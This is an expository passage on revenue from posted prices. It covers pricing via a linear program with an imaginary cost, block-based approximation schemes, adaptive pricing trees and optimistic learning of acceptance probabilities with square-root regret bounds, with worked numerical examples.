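When there are many units, solving a linear program is enough to find good prices and a good order. Suppose there are two units and ten buyers whose values are uniform on 0 to 100. If supply were unlimited, the seller would charge everyone 50 and sell five units on average. If each unit also cost the seller 60, the best price would rise to 80. Each buyer would accept that price with probability one fifth, so average sales would be two. In general, the seller raises this imaginary cost until average sales match the supply,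 then makes offers to the buyers in order from the highest price to the lowest.

In the example, the real limit of two units reduces average revenue from 160 to 121. The guarantee is the same fraction that Yan proved for k units, but the seller doesn't have to simulate an auction. The guarantee also holds against posted prices that change during the sale, so changing prices gains little when there are many units. The seller needs about 64 units to be sure of losing at most 5%, and about 1,600 to be sure of losing at most 1%.

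With fewer units, the order matters more, but Chakraborty and colleagues noticed that it still hardly matters within a block of consecutive buyers who are all unlikely to accept. The order within a block makes a difference only if two or more of its buyers would accept. If their acceptance probabilities add up to 1%, that happens at most one time in 20,000. The seller can therefore divide the sale into a limited number of blocks and decide only which block each buyer joins and at what price. A buyer who is likely to accept forms a block alone.

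To assign buyers to blocks, the seller rounds the acceptance probabilities, considers the buyers one at a time, and keeps a table of the best revenue for every combination of how full the blocks are. For a fixed number of blocks, the table's size is polynomial in the number of buyers. But with 100 blocks, a direct version would grow with roughly the 200th power of the number of buyers, so the scheme is mainly of theoretical interest.

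If prices and order can respond to earlier sales, the plan becomes a tree with a branch for each possible result. Adapting can raise revenue by a constant fraction even with two units. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a nearly optimal tree needs few branches, which gives an approximation scheme for this case too.

Later researchers extended these ideas to broader problems. In 2018, Fu and others gave a scheme for a general class of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, assuming that each random quantity has a fixed number of possible values. Peng and Tang list further schemes from 2021 by Liu and others and by Segev and Singla. For amounts with three possible values, the highest of which is the same for every amount, Agrawal and colleagues found a faster kind of scheme, whose running time also grows only polynomially as the permitted loss shrinks.

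### Learning prices from yes and no

All these methods assume that the seller knows how likely each buyer is to accept each price. A new seller may not know this, and learns only whether each buyer accepts the offered price.

Agarwal and colleagues, a different group from Agrawal and colleagues, study a seller who repeats the same sale T times. Buyers' values are drawn anew each time from the same unknown distributions. The seller's regret is the total revenue lost compared with one who knew the distributions from the start. If the best fast pricing method guarantees only a fraction of the best possible revenue from posted prices, they measure regret against that fraction, since a seller with limited computing power can't expect to do better.

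The method is deliberately optimistic. Before each sale, the seller estimates the probability that each buyer accepts each price, adds a margin for error, and adjusts the estimates so that they never rise with price. The seller then computes prices as if these estimates were correct.

Suppose a buyer accepted a price of 50 in 90 of 200 offers, a rate of 0.45. With 20 possible prices and a 1% chance of error, the margin is 0.14, so the seller proceeds as if the rate were 0.59. After 20,000 offers, the margin is 0.014. If the optimistic estimate makes a price look good, the seller tries it, and either earns about as much as expected or learns that the estimate was too high. The seller makes few offers at prices that look bad even with the margin added.

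If a buyer has m possible values between 0 and 1 and there are n buyers, the total regret is at most of the order of

n·√(m·T·log(m·n·T)).

The square root of T appears because the error after j offers is about 1/√j, and these errors add up to about 2√T over T offers. With four times as many sales, the total loss roughly doubles, so the loss per sale roughly halves. The proof counts an error about an offer only when the seller makes that offer, so mistakes about rarely used prices add little to the total loss.

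A seller who first tested every price equally often and then settled on the best would do worse in the long run. The known regret bound for that approach grows with T^(2/3), where T is the number of sales. For a million sales, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the square root of T is 1,000. Singla and Wang had already found a method with square-root regret in 2024 for one object and a known order. For ten buyers with 20 possible values each, the new bound is about 140 times smaller than theirs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

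Agarwal and colleagues show that if values can be any number in a range, rather than one from a finite list, no method that sees only yes-or-no responses can guarantee regret below the order of T^(2/3). Singla and Wang avoid this limit by assuming a form of regularity.

The distributions must also stay the same from one sale to the next. Gatmiry and others showed that if an adversary can change them every time, the regret in the gambler's version of the problem can grow in proportion to T, so the loss per sale never shrinks.
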